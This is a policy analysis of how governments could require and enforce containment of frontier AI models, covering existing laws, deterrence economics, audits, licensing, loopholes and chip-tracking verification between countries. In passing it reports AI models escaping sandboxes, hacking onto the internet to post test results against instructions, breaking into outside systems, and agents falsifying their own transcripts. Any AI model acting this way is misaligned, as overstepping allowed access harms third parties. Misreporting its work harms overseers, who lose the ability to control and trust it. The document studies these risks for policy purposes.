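| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Models offered in the EU; strictest duties above 10²⁵ operations | Secure the model and reduce systemic risk; the voluntary code lists sandboxes |
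| China's Interim Measures | In force; suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws | Generative AI services for the Chinese public | Security assessment for some services |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in Congress; $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | Companies selling access to systems that used over $100 million of compute, with $500 million in revenue | Be able to shut the system down |
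| White House Joint Commitment | Voluntary; none | Six American companies | Prevent models from hacking in unintended ways |
| Paris Call | Voluntary; none | Six countries and ten companies | Be able to interrupt a model |

### Four developers under these rules

Four hypothetical developers show how much these rules leave out. Each has used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that is very good at hacking, and each tests it in a cheap sandbox connected to its office network.

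The first is a large American company that earns $10 billion a year from AI and sells its models in Europe. Nearly everything in the table applies to it. It has to publish a plan, follow it, report on internal use and, from 2028, pay an auditor under Illinois law. In Europe it has to secure the model and reduce the risks, and regulators there might well object to the sandbox. But in California the sandbox is lawful unless the company's own plan promised something better or Bonta's argument succeeds in court. The Kill Switch Act would let the government order the shutdown of a model the company sells, but perhaps not because of an escape during a test. Under American statutes, then, the developer with the most duties could still choose light containment for a very capable model.

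The second is a start-up with 30 employees and $40 million in revenue, whose investors paid for the training. Because it is above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold, California requires it only to disclose some basic facts at release, report critical incidents and be honest about catastrophic risk, and SB 53 sets no fine if it fails to. It does not have to give anyone a plan for containing the model or a summary of its internal use. The Kill Switch Act would not apply to it. If the start-up offers the model in Europe, it has the same duties on systemic risk as the large company, so the EU would be its strictest regulator. With half the compute, the model would fall outside the Californian and New York laws but would still be at ten times the European threshold.

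California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

The third developer is a Chinese laboratory that publishes its model's weights and earns $300 million a year. SB 53's definitions don't mention where a developer is based, but this laboratory earns too little for California to require a plan from it. If it earned $600 million, the law could require one, but the attorney general would have to enforce that against a company in China. The Kill Switch Act suits open-weight models poorly because the laboratory can stop its own servers but can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded. The EU exempts open models from some paperwork, but not those that pose systemic risk, so the laboratory would have to meet the full set of duties if it offered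 the model there. In China, the Interim Measures would apply if the laboratory ran a chatbot for the public. They would not cover its internal tests, and they may not cover a laboratory that publishes weights and lets others provide the service.

The fourth is a secret project that an American defence agency runs on its own computers. It sells nothing, so the Kill Switch Act would not cover it. New York's law defines a "person" as an individual or a non-governmental organisation, which excludes the agency. California's SB 53 leaves lawful federal activity out of its definition of catastrophic risk, and if a private contractor trained the model, the law would not apply where it strictly conflicted with the federal contract. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for defence or national security. None of these rules would cover a secret project in China or Russia either.

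The pledges don't cover the fourth developer, a government with its own project, either. The White House commitment binds companies, though only morally. At the Paris meeting, governments agreed as regulators to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, but they did not agree to contain their own models. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards have to cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. The state laws have begun to do this for large companies. Covering a government's own project would require either a law that binds that government or an agreement with other governments.

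## How can a government catch and deter violations at home?

A government can do little about another country's secret project, but it has courts and inspectors for the companies on its own territory. To keep them to a containment rule, it has to make breaking the rule a bad bet. A violation doesn't pay when

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that the government detects and punishes it, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the developer's gain.

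Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, about the minimum for a large developer under California's SB 53, can gain $100 million by using a model outside its box. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of that revenue. Even if the state were certain to catch the company, it would have to prove more than 100 separate violations for the fines to exceed the gain. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would set a maximum fine of $20 million a day, which would equal the company's annual revenue after 25 days.

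A low chance of detection weakens even the larger penalty. The table shows how long the violation would have to last before the expected fine equalled the $100 million gain.

| Maximum fine | Certain detection | 10% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million, once | Never | Never | Never |
| $2 million a day | 50 days | 500 days | 5,000 days |
| $20 million a day | 5 days | 50 days | 500 days |

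The $20 million rate in the bottom row is less relevant to secret violations because it is mainly for companies that defy an emergency order, and the government can't issue an order about an incident it doesn't know about. A developer that hid its violation would face the $2 million rate at most. If the uncontained model added more than $2 million a day to its profits, the developer would gain more than it was fined, however long the violation lasted.

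The gain from breaking the rules is also likely to grow. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) expects companies to have stronger reasons to break their transparency promises as models become more capable, because each delay will cost them more revenue. The same should be true of promises to contain a model, so a fixed fine would deter less every year.

In the formula, doubling the fine deters as much as doubling the chance of detection, and it costs the government much less. But a company can't pay more than it has. With a 1% chance of detection, deterring a $100 million gain takes a $10 billion fine, which is 20 years of this company's revenue. Once the required fine exceeds what the company can pay, deterrence requires better detection or penalties, such as prison, that fall on executives personally.

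Fines for causing a catastrophe have a worse problem. Suppose a developer thinks that running a model uncontained has a 90% chance of earning it $10 billion and a 10% chance of killing everyone. If the law punishes only catastrophes, this developer will never pay a fine, because either no catastrophe happens or nobody is left to collect. The penalty has to apply to running the model uncontained, whether or not anything goes wrong, and somebody has to detect the violation before a catastrophe happens.

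A good test of each tool is therefore whether it would catch or deter the concealment described earlier, in which a company shows inspectors a sealed test machine while a second copy of the model helps its engineers on the office network.

### Incident reports

Incident reports would probably miss the second copy, because it could work for months without causing an incident. They also depend on what the developer knows. SB 53's 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists "discover" among the terms the law leaves undefined. At OpenAI, one team noticed the models' unintended internet access 55 days before staff connected the attack on Hugging Face to those models. Even if the law had clearly covered the escape, lawyers could have argued about when the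 deadline began.

Large developers in California must also report regularly on the risks of internal use, which is closer to what a regulator needs to know about the second copy. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* explains how little these reports can do. Companies file them privately, because legislators dropped a requirement to publish them after fierce industry opposition. A single science adviser at the Office of Emergency Services reviews them, and one who found something alarming could do little more than write to the attorney general.

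In the same article, Transformer describes an unreleased OpenAI model that ignored instructions to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI withdrew the model until it had better safeguards, although no law required this. The public learned of the incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

In their Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi and her coauthors say that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also say that deciding how to sort that information is one of the main choices the state has to make. One adviser could not sort the reports alone for long if they became common.

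The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would widen the duty. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, so the escape at OpenAI would be much more likely to qualify. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own reporting, audit and transparency duties for frontier AI, so it would replace much of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

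### Whistleblowers

The engineers who use the second copy know that it exists. If there are 50 of them and each has a 0.5% chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one does is 22%. If better whistleblower protection raises each engineer's chance to 2%, the chance that at least one reports rises to 64%, which nearly triples the expected penalty. Whistleblowing is probably the cheapest way for a government to detect this kind of violation.

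SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who report catastrophic risks or violations of the law, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to report them internally. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these employees can sue over retaliation, although SB 53 gives private individuals no right to sue over other violations. If an employee shows that retaliation probably played a part in the company's action, the company must prove that it had legitimate reasons for that action.

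California's AI law protects too narrow a group of whistleblowers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The final law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary software engineer who uses the second copy every day may not be covered, though California's general whistleblower law could still help. A containment rule should protect anyone who works near the model, including contractors.

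Legal protection may not be enough to make employees feel safe reporting violations. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right, engineers who hear about such a dispute may become less willing to report violations.

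### Audits

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) described its approach as "trust but verify", and SB 53 followed it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic verification, so the state must rely on news reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Compulsory audits are meant to fill this gap. An auditor can read the company's procedures, inspect the sealed machine and check its network logs. But an auditor who visits once a year and sees only what the company provides could easily miss a second copy of the AI on another network.

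Tests of the model itself are also inconclusive, because a model that stays in its sandbox during an audit may behave differently when the developer uses it day to day. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test.

Auditors may also be reluctant to fail the companies that hire them, since a reputation for doing so could lose them clients. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California assemblymember behind one of the state's new auditor laws, points out in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, which can create a conflict of interest.

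The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) tries to correct this by putting the auditor's business at risk. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a government-licensed verifier, which would judge whether their precautions were adequate as well as whether they had followed their plans. The verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. Verifiers would therefore have a good reason to document the problems they find.

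However, the bill defines adequate protection as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a developer could argue that a very useful model needs only a light sandbox. After the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam called for the bill to address containment directly (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

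### Resident evaluators

An evaluator who works inside the company has a better chance of hearing about the second copy. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. TheZvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, and one of the claims they will check is that models have not tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use. Current American law does not require any audit to examine this.

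The assessors have less access than an employee, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if employees outside a pre-approved list approach Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where engineers would probably mention a second copy long before it appeared in a document. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

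Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This safeguard is useful because a regulator who read about several refusals would know what to investigate.

Anthropic's first resident evaluator is Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for the work and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that resident evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

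AI companies and evaluators have also disagreed over who controls publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing sources, that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over evaluators' reports. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It says it lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI says it redacts only confidential information.

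Outside scrutiny can improve containment even when the law doesn't require it. In 2026 outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and the company has since extended that monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations of its most capable models. But a developer that intended to break a containment rule would not invite such testers, or would choose them carefully. A law could require every large developer to accept resident evaluators assigned by the regulator and paid from a levy on the industry.

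Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology says in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers can't change what companies do unless other tools back them up. Somebody needs the power to act on what the testers find.

### Licences

Under a licensing system, the developer needs permission before it starts. The legal publication Lawfare compares this to aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration approves a new aeroplane before it flies, and other rules cover who may fly it and how to maintain it.

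The 2025 Senate bill would ban deployment without federal testing, which would work much like requiring a licence for release. Developers would also have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, according to Biometric Update. But the engineers' second copy never leaves the company, so the ban would probably not affect it. A licence would cover the internal uses that worry Toh only if developers needed one before using a model themselves.

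If developers needed a licence before training, a regulator could inspect the box before the model existed. Training without a licence would be a violation, so the government wouldn't have to prove that the model was dangerous. The regulator would still have to find unlicensed training, and licensing wouldn't help it find a second copy of a model. But the government could threaten to suspend a licence, which is a stronger threat than a fine. A two-year suspension would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue $1 billion in sales, a thousand times California's maximum fine for one violation.

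Licensing needs a regulator that understands the models, and governments may lack the computing power to study them. In Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier warns that only people with access to the chips can do the research needed to hold developers to account. Without a capable regulator, governments have to improvise. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that the US government lifted its June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models, and a reported limit on OpenAI's next model, within weeks after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency with clear rules on testing.

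The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use, but only over an imminent catastrophic risk. It would not require developers to be licensed. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a new finding. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill and has championed licensed verifiers, wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before the risk is imminent. That power seems especially important for containment, since a known flaw in the box may not look like an imminent catastrophe until a model finds it.

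### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes, so the government doesn't have to specify precautions in advance. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that California dropped liability provisions from SB 53 as the bill moved through the legislature. Courts can still award damages. In the Broadband Breakfast discussion, the law professor Ellen Goodman pointed to social media, where lawsuits did much of the regulating in the absence of legislation, most recently through a $17 billion settlement between Meta and state attorneys general.

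A lawsuit doesn't help find a second copy that hasn't yet harmed anybody. Victims also have to know whom to sue. Two organisations hadn't noticed that Anthropic's models had broken into their systems until Anthropic told them.

Liability also deters too little when the damage could exceed what the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $2 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose at most $2 billion, so its own expected loss is only $20 million a year. If a better box would remove the risk for $50 million a year, society should want the developer to buy it, but the developer would save money by not doing so.

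Compulsory insurance can narrow this gap. If the developer had to carry $20 billion of cover, its insurer would expect to pay out $200 million a year, and should be willing to lower the premium by well over $50 million for a better box. The insurer would also want to inspect the box first. But insurers usually set prices from past claims, and there have been few claims for escaped AI systems. No insurer could pay for a worldwide catastrophe, so insurance is much better suited to limited harms such as the break-ins of 2026.

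### How can a developer avoid a rule legally?

A developer may be able to save money by complying with the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) calls this "avoision" and describes three ways to do it under the EU AI Act, each with a precedent from another industry.

The first way to evade a law is to fall outside its scope. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to produce similar crops that were not technically "genetically modified". The AI Act covers systems that operate with some autonomy, so a company might add a person who approves each output and argue that the system has no autonomy. Adding that person may not make anyone safer, because people tend to rely too much on AI advice. A containment rule that applied only to models acting "without human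 approval" would encourage companies to hire someone to approve every action with little review.

Developers could also use exemptions to avoid the rules. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. The AI Act also exempts models that companies develop and use solely for scientific research. A developer could describe the second copy as a research tool, and that might be accurate, since its engineers would be using it to do AI research.

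The third is to qualify for a category with lighter requirements. Chrysler designed a car in 2001 to count as a light truck under American environmental rules. To avoid an import tax on trucks, it imported the vehicles as passenger cars and then removed the rear seats. A developer could similarly stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, 1% below the American states' threshold, and end up with almost the same model.

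Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. The Act's heaviest fines are 7% of global revenue, so companies have good reason to look for legal ways to avoid its duties. They acknowledge that there is little evidence so far of companies doing this under the Act, so they rely on older cases.

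Higher fines don't help here because there is no violation to detect, so *p* is zero, and a larger penalty only makes a legal way out more attractive. A regulator could respond by designating developers according to what their models can do, regardless of how much training the models involved or what the project is called. The FRONTIER Act gives its regulator less discretion, with power to raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not to lower them. If training became more efficient, dangerous models could fall outside the law, and the regulator could not bring them back under it.

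Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that rules fail if the people they regulate privately reject them. Engineers who think a containment rule is pointless will know where its loopholes are, and the government needs these same engineers as whistleblowers. A rule they consider sensible would be easier to enforce, which is a good reason to involve them in writing it.

### Would strict rules favour large companies?

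Much of the cost of resident evaluators, licences and insurance doesn't depend on a company's size. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $40 million. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned of "regulatory moats" in a September 2026 paper, according to Broadband Breakfast. Large developers have sometimes supported such rules, as OpenAI does with the FRONTIER Act.

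The usual answer is to exempt small companies, as the company-based regulation favoured by Ball and Ramakrishnan would. The FRONTIER Act does this in steps. Every developer above the compute threshold would have to report incidents and publish basic information about its models. Yearly audits would be required only for developers with both $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and licensed verifiers only at the much higher level described above. The spending threshold would spare most start-ups the audits, but the revenue threshold would also exempt a well-funded company with almost no sales, however dangerous its model was.

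In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) accept that regulation can be very expensive. Quality rules, for example, are estimated to add 23% to the cost of concrete in nuclear plants and 41% to the cost of steel. But they expect AI to do much of the work of compliance cheaply, including testing models, writing reports and watching for incidents. Small companies would benefit most, because these costs are hardest for them to bear. O'Keefe and Frazier propose "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only once AI can bring the cost of compliance below a set level.

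This is a promising way to reduce paperwork, but a trigger seems risky for a containment rule. An AI system that can reliably test and monitor frontier models may itself be capable enough to need containment, so a rule that waits for one could take effect too late. Inspectors would also have to be careful with evidence that AI systems produce about one another, since OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own transcripts.

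O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that regulation can stay expensive after AI automates many of the tasks it requires. For containment, the largest burden may be the sales and research that a developer gives up while its model is in the box. Automation can shorten the wait if it makes testing faster, but it can't replace the income lost in the meantime. A small company with one model would find that loss much harder to survive than a large company that can keep selling its older models.

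## How could countries verify each other's compliance?

Neither the United States nor China can order inspections of offices in the other country. If the two agreed to contain their most dangerous models, each would want a way to check that the other was complying. Otherwise each might expect the other to cheat, and in Carlsmith's stag hunt that expectation can be enough to start a race that neither wants.

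Most research on verification concerns agreements that limit how much compute a country uses for AI and what it uses the compute for. Much of this work would also help verify a containment rule, but it leaves some difficult parts of the problem unsolved.

### Why do most proposals start with chips?

A model's weights are a file, and nobody outside a building can tell how many copies are inside. Chips are easier to track. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons: large training runs need buildings full of equipment and a lot of electricity, governments can restrict who buys the chips, and the number of operations the chips perform is a rough measure of what a model can do.

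Training a frontier model also takes many chips. The earlier example's run of 10²⁶ operations, or 69 million chip-hours at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, would take 100,000 chips about a month.

Very few companies can make these chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) counts fewer than 20 factories that produce the leading AI chips. Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips than look for the data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, most of which probably contain no AI chips, and several small ones may be able to train a model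 together.

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that wherever somebody has enough chips to break an agreement, those chips must be under control. This gives inspectors three tasks:

1. Stop the sites they monitor from breaking the agreement.
2. Bring all new chips into monitored sites.
3. Find existing chips that somebody has hidden.

Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight published proposals by task and found that the proposals focused mostly on the first task. Their analysis covers specialised AI chips but not ordinary processors or gaming cards, and it is limited to what is technically possible.

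### How can inspectors tell what a declared data centre is doing?

Inspectors can visit a data centre that a country has declared, count its chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removes any. Finding out what the chips are calculating is much harder. Nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that permitted and prohibited computations leave no physical traces to tell them apart.

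One solution is to repeat some of the work:

1. The operator keeps a log of every job its chips run, including the code and data. It gives the inspectors a hash of each entry, a short code calculated from the entry that would no longer match if anyone altered it.
2. The inspectors choose some entries at random.
3. A data centre that both countries trust runs those jobs again and reports only whether the results match.
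4. The inspectors add up the chip-hours they can account for and work out whether enough are left over for a violation.

Random checks can catch false records even when they are rare. If a fraction *p* of the records are false, the chance that *k* checks find at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who falsifies one record in a thousand, however many records there are.

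The last step is harder in a country with many chips. Suppose inspectors can account for 95% of chip-hours. A country with 10,000 chips would have 360,000 unexplained chip-hours a month, so it would need 16 years to complete a secret run of 10²⁶ operations. A country with a million chips would have 36 million a month and could finish in under two months. To stretch that to at least two years, inspectors would have to account for about 99.6% of the second country's chip-hours.

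Repeating work also requires the operator to hand over its code, at least to a machine, and Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted data centre "a tall order". They think an easier method is promising. Inspectors could divide the chips into groups of, say, 128 and sharply limit how much data each group can exchange with the outside. Chips that train a model together must keep sending each other large updates to the weights, whereas answers to users' questions are mostly short pieces of text. A limit between those two sizes would let the chips serve customers but not join a large training run, and inspectors could check it with cameras and network equipment without reading any code. However, the limit may also block legitimate uses that need more data, such as making videos, and new training methods might get round it.

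Power meters are less reliable on their own. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic, but researchers tested it on operators who weren't trying to fool it. Scher and Thiergart suspect that a government could disguise training as ordinary use if it let the training run 20% slower.

If the inspectors still can't tell what a site is doing, they can have it switched off and check that it stays off. This is the main reason Koopmanschap and Barten consider the first task solvable. They are probably right about the engineering, but a government that relied on the site for its economy or its army might refuse to switch it off.

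### How can inspectors keep track of new chips?

For the second task, a register would track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site. Members would by default refuse any transfer outside the system, and would halt production at any factory they couldn't track. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today, because a factory for advanced chips would be too large and complex to build in secret.

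The practical experience with verification comes from American export controls, which aim to keep advanced chips out of China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes methods that could be in use within about a year and could later help monitor international agreements on AI.

The most direct way to verify compliance is to visit the data centre and check serial numbers, but a determined smuggler can fake them. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that they showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers after the real ones had been removed. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that the equipment works, and suggest that a running chip could also prove its identity with a secret key stored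 inside it.

The same key can be used to check a chip's location remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after four milliseconds must have come from within 400 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light. The public internet is slower than this limit, which leaves some room for cheating with faster private lines. Anyone who extracted the key could also make another chip answer in place of the original.

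Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is very little for an industry this size. The method works only once somebody has installed and connected the chip, so it can't detect theft during shipping. A strictly air-gapped machine couldn't respond to the servers either. This is awkward for a containment rule, because inspectors would have to visit the most isolated machines in person.

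A simpler method is for the regulator to ask to see some of the chips. It picks serial numbers at random, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate. Suppose an owner of 100,000 chips has secretly sold 1,000 of them. A request for 300 chips has a 95% chance of including at least one that was sold.

Some chip tracking is already happening. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its location-tracking tool. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the world's frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million. The Chip Security Act, which would make chipmakers track exported chips, is still a bill, according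 to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

These are all checks by the United States on chips it sells to others. Under a treaty, chips in Texas and any chips that China makes for itself would also have to respond to servers that their own government doesn't run. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they don't cover how the two countries would check each other's domestic enforcement.

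### How hard is it to hide chips?

The third task is to find chips that nobody has declared. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has identified large data centres that house 15% of the 20.2 million chips, or about three million. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but knowing the owner doesn't always reveal where the chips are. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller and unknown owners.

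Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could therefore have at most about a million chips. That isn't very reassuring, because at the speed assumed above, a cluster of that size could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three days.

A large AI data centre is hard to hide because of its cooling. A site equivalent to 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a common unit for comparing AI chips, uses about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. It needs cooling towers or large chillers, although the building can be as small as 2,000 square metres. That much cooling on a small building stands out from above, since only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. In one test, software that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above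 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. A site with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Electricity records don't help much in finding a site that small either, because millions of businesses in the United States have similar power demand.

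Koopmanschap and Barten define the "enforcement breaking point" of a policy as the amount of compute below which it no longer works. Four of the eight proposals they examined would prohibit training above a fixed limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table below shows why the search for hidden chips fails first. It combines Koopmanschap and Barten's description of each site with the time it would need for a forbidden training run.

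| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Power | Visible signs | Time for 10²⁷ operations | Time for 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Very large cooling plant | 9.5 months | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | 7.9 years | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like a hospital's | 79 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning | 790 years | 9.5 months |

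If only models trained with more than 10²⁷ operations are dangerous, anyone breaking the agreement would need roughly 100,000 chips, and inspectors would have a good chance of finding them. If the limit has to be 10²⁴, someone could exceed it in a month at a site that looks like a hospital. A lower limit affects the other two tasks less, because inspectors already know where the chips are. Those tasks become more expensive, since more people can break the agreement, but they remain possible. The limit would have to fall as better methods reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model.

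These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The owner could generate electricity on site to stay out of the utility's records. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that even a seabed site of 100,000 chips is technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions, and satellites would probably detect the construction. A site in an old mine would be easier to maintain, and one in an ordinary industrial building easier still, because deliveries and staff would attract no attention.

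False alarms are another difficulty. If a method wrongly flagged 1% of a million ordinary buildings, it would produce 10,000 false alarms, far more than any inspectorate could visit. Ansari found no published study that measures power monitoring's false alarm rate.

If countries succeed at the second task, they have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts, because no new ones can reach a secret site. Chips already hidden by then could last a long time, though. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a hidden stock of 100,000 would lose only about 450 a year.

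The International Atomic Energy Agency failed to discover Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s partly because it relied heavily on routine inspections of declared sites. It now combines inspections with a broad range of other information about each country. The 10-megawatt figure for AI comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do considerably better.

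### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for large-scale AI work (thousands of chips running for months), meant to check compliance without exposing either side's secrets. Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip records what it runs, for confidential analysis | Someone in the supply chain may have tampered with it |
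| Network taps | Devices intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors repeat a sample of the declared work and use sensors to check that nothing else ran | Needs a trusted data centre and faces unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through protected channels | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
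| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

Several imperfect layers can together catch most violations. If each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, independently of the others, the last three would catch it 87.5% of the time and all six 98.4%. But the layers may not be independent. A government that can scare its engineers into staying silent weakens both whistleblowing and interviews, and a hostile chip supplier might compromise more than one kind of device.

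The verification layers that depend on people are the closest to ready because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical layers until research has made substantial progress.

Scher and Thiergart reached a similar conclusion in November 2024. They estimated that a chip register, physical counts and satellite searches could be ready in under a year, and joint monitoring of who and what enters and leaves a data centre in under two. Checking a chip's location by signal delay would take two to four years, and tamper-evident casings for chips would take one to five. Most of the methods they surveyed still needed years of research. But they thought countries could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, because physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, inspectors can check a machine's location in person.

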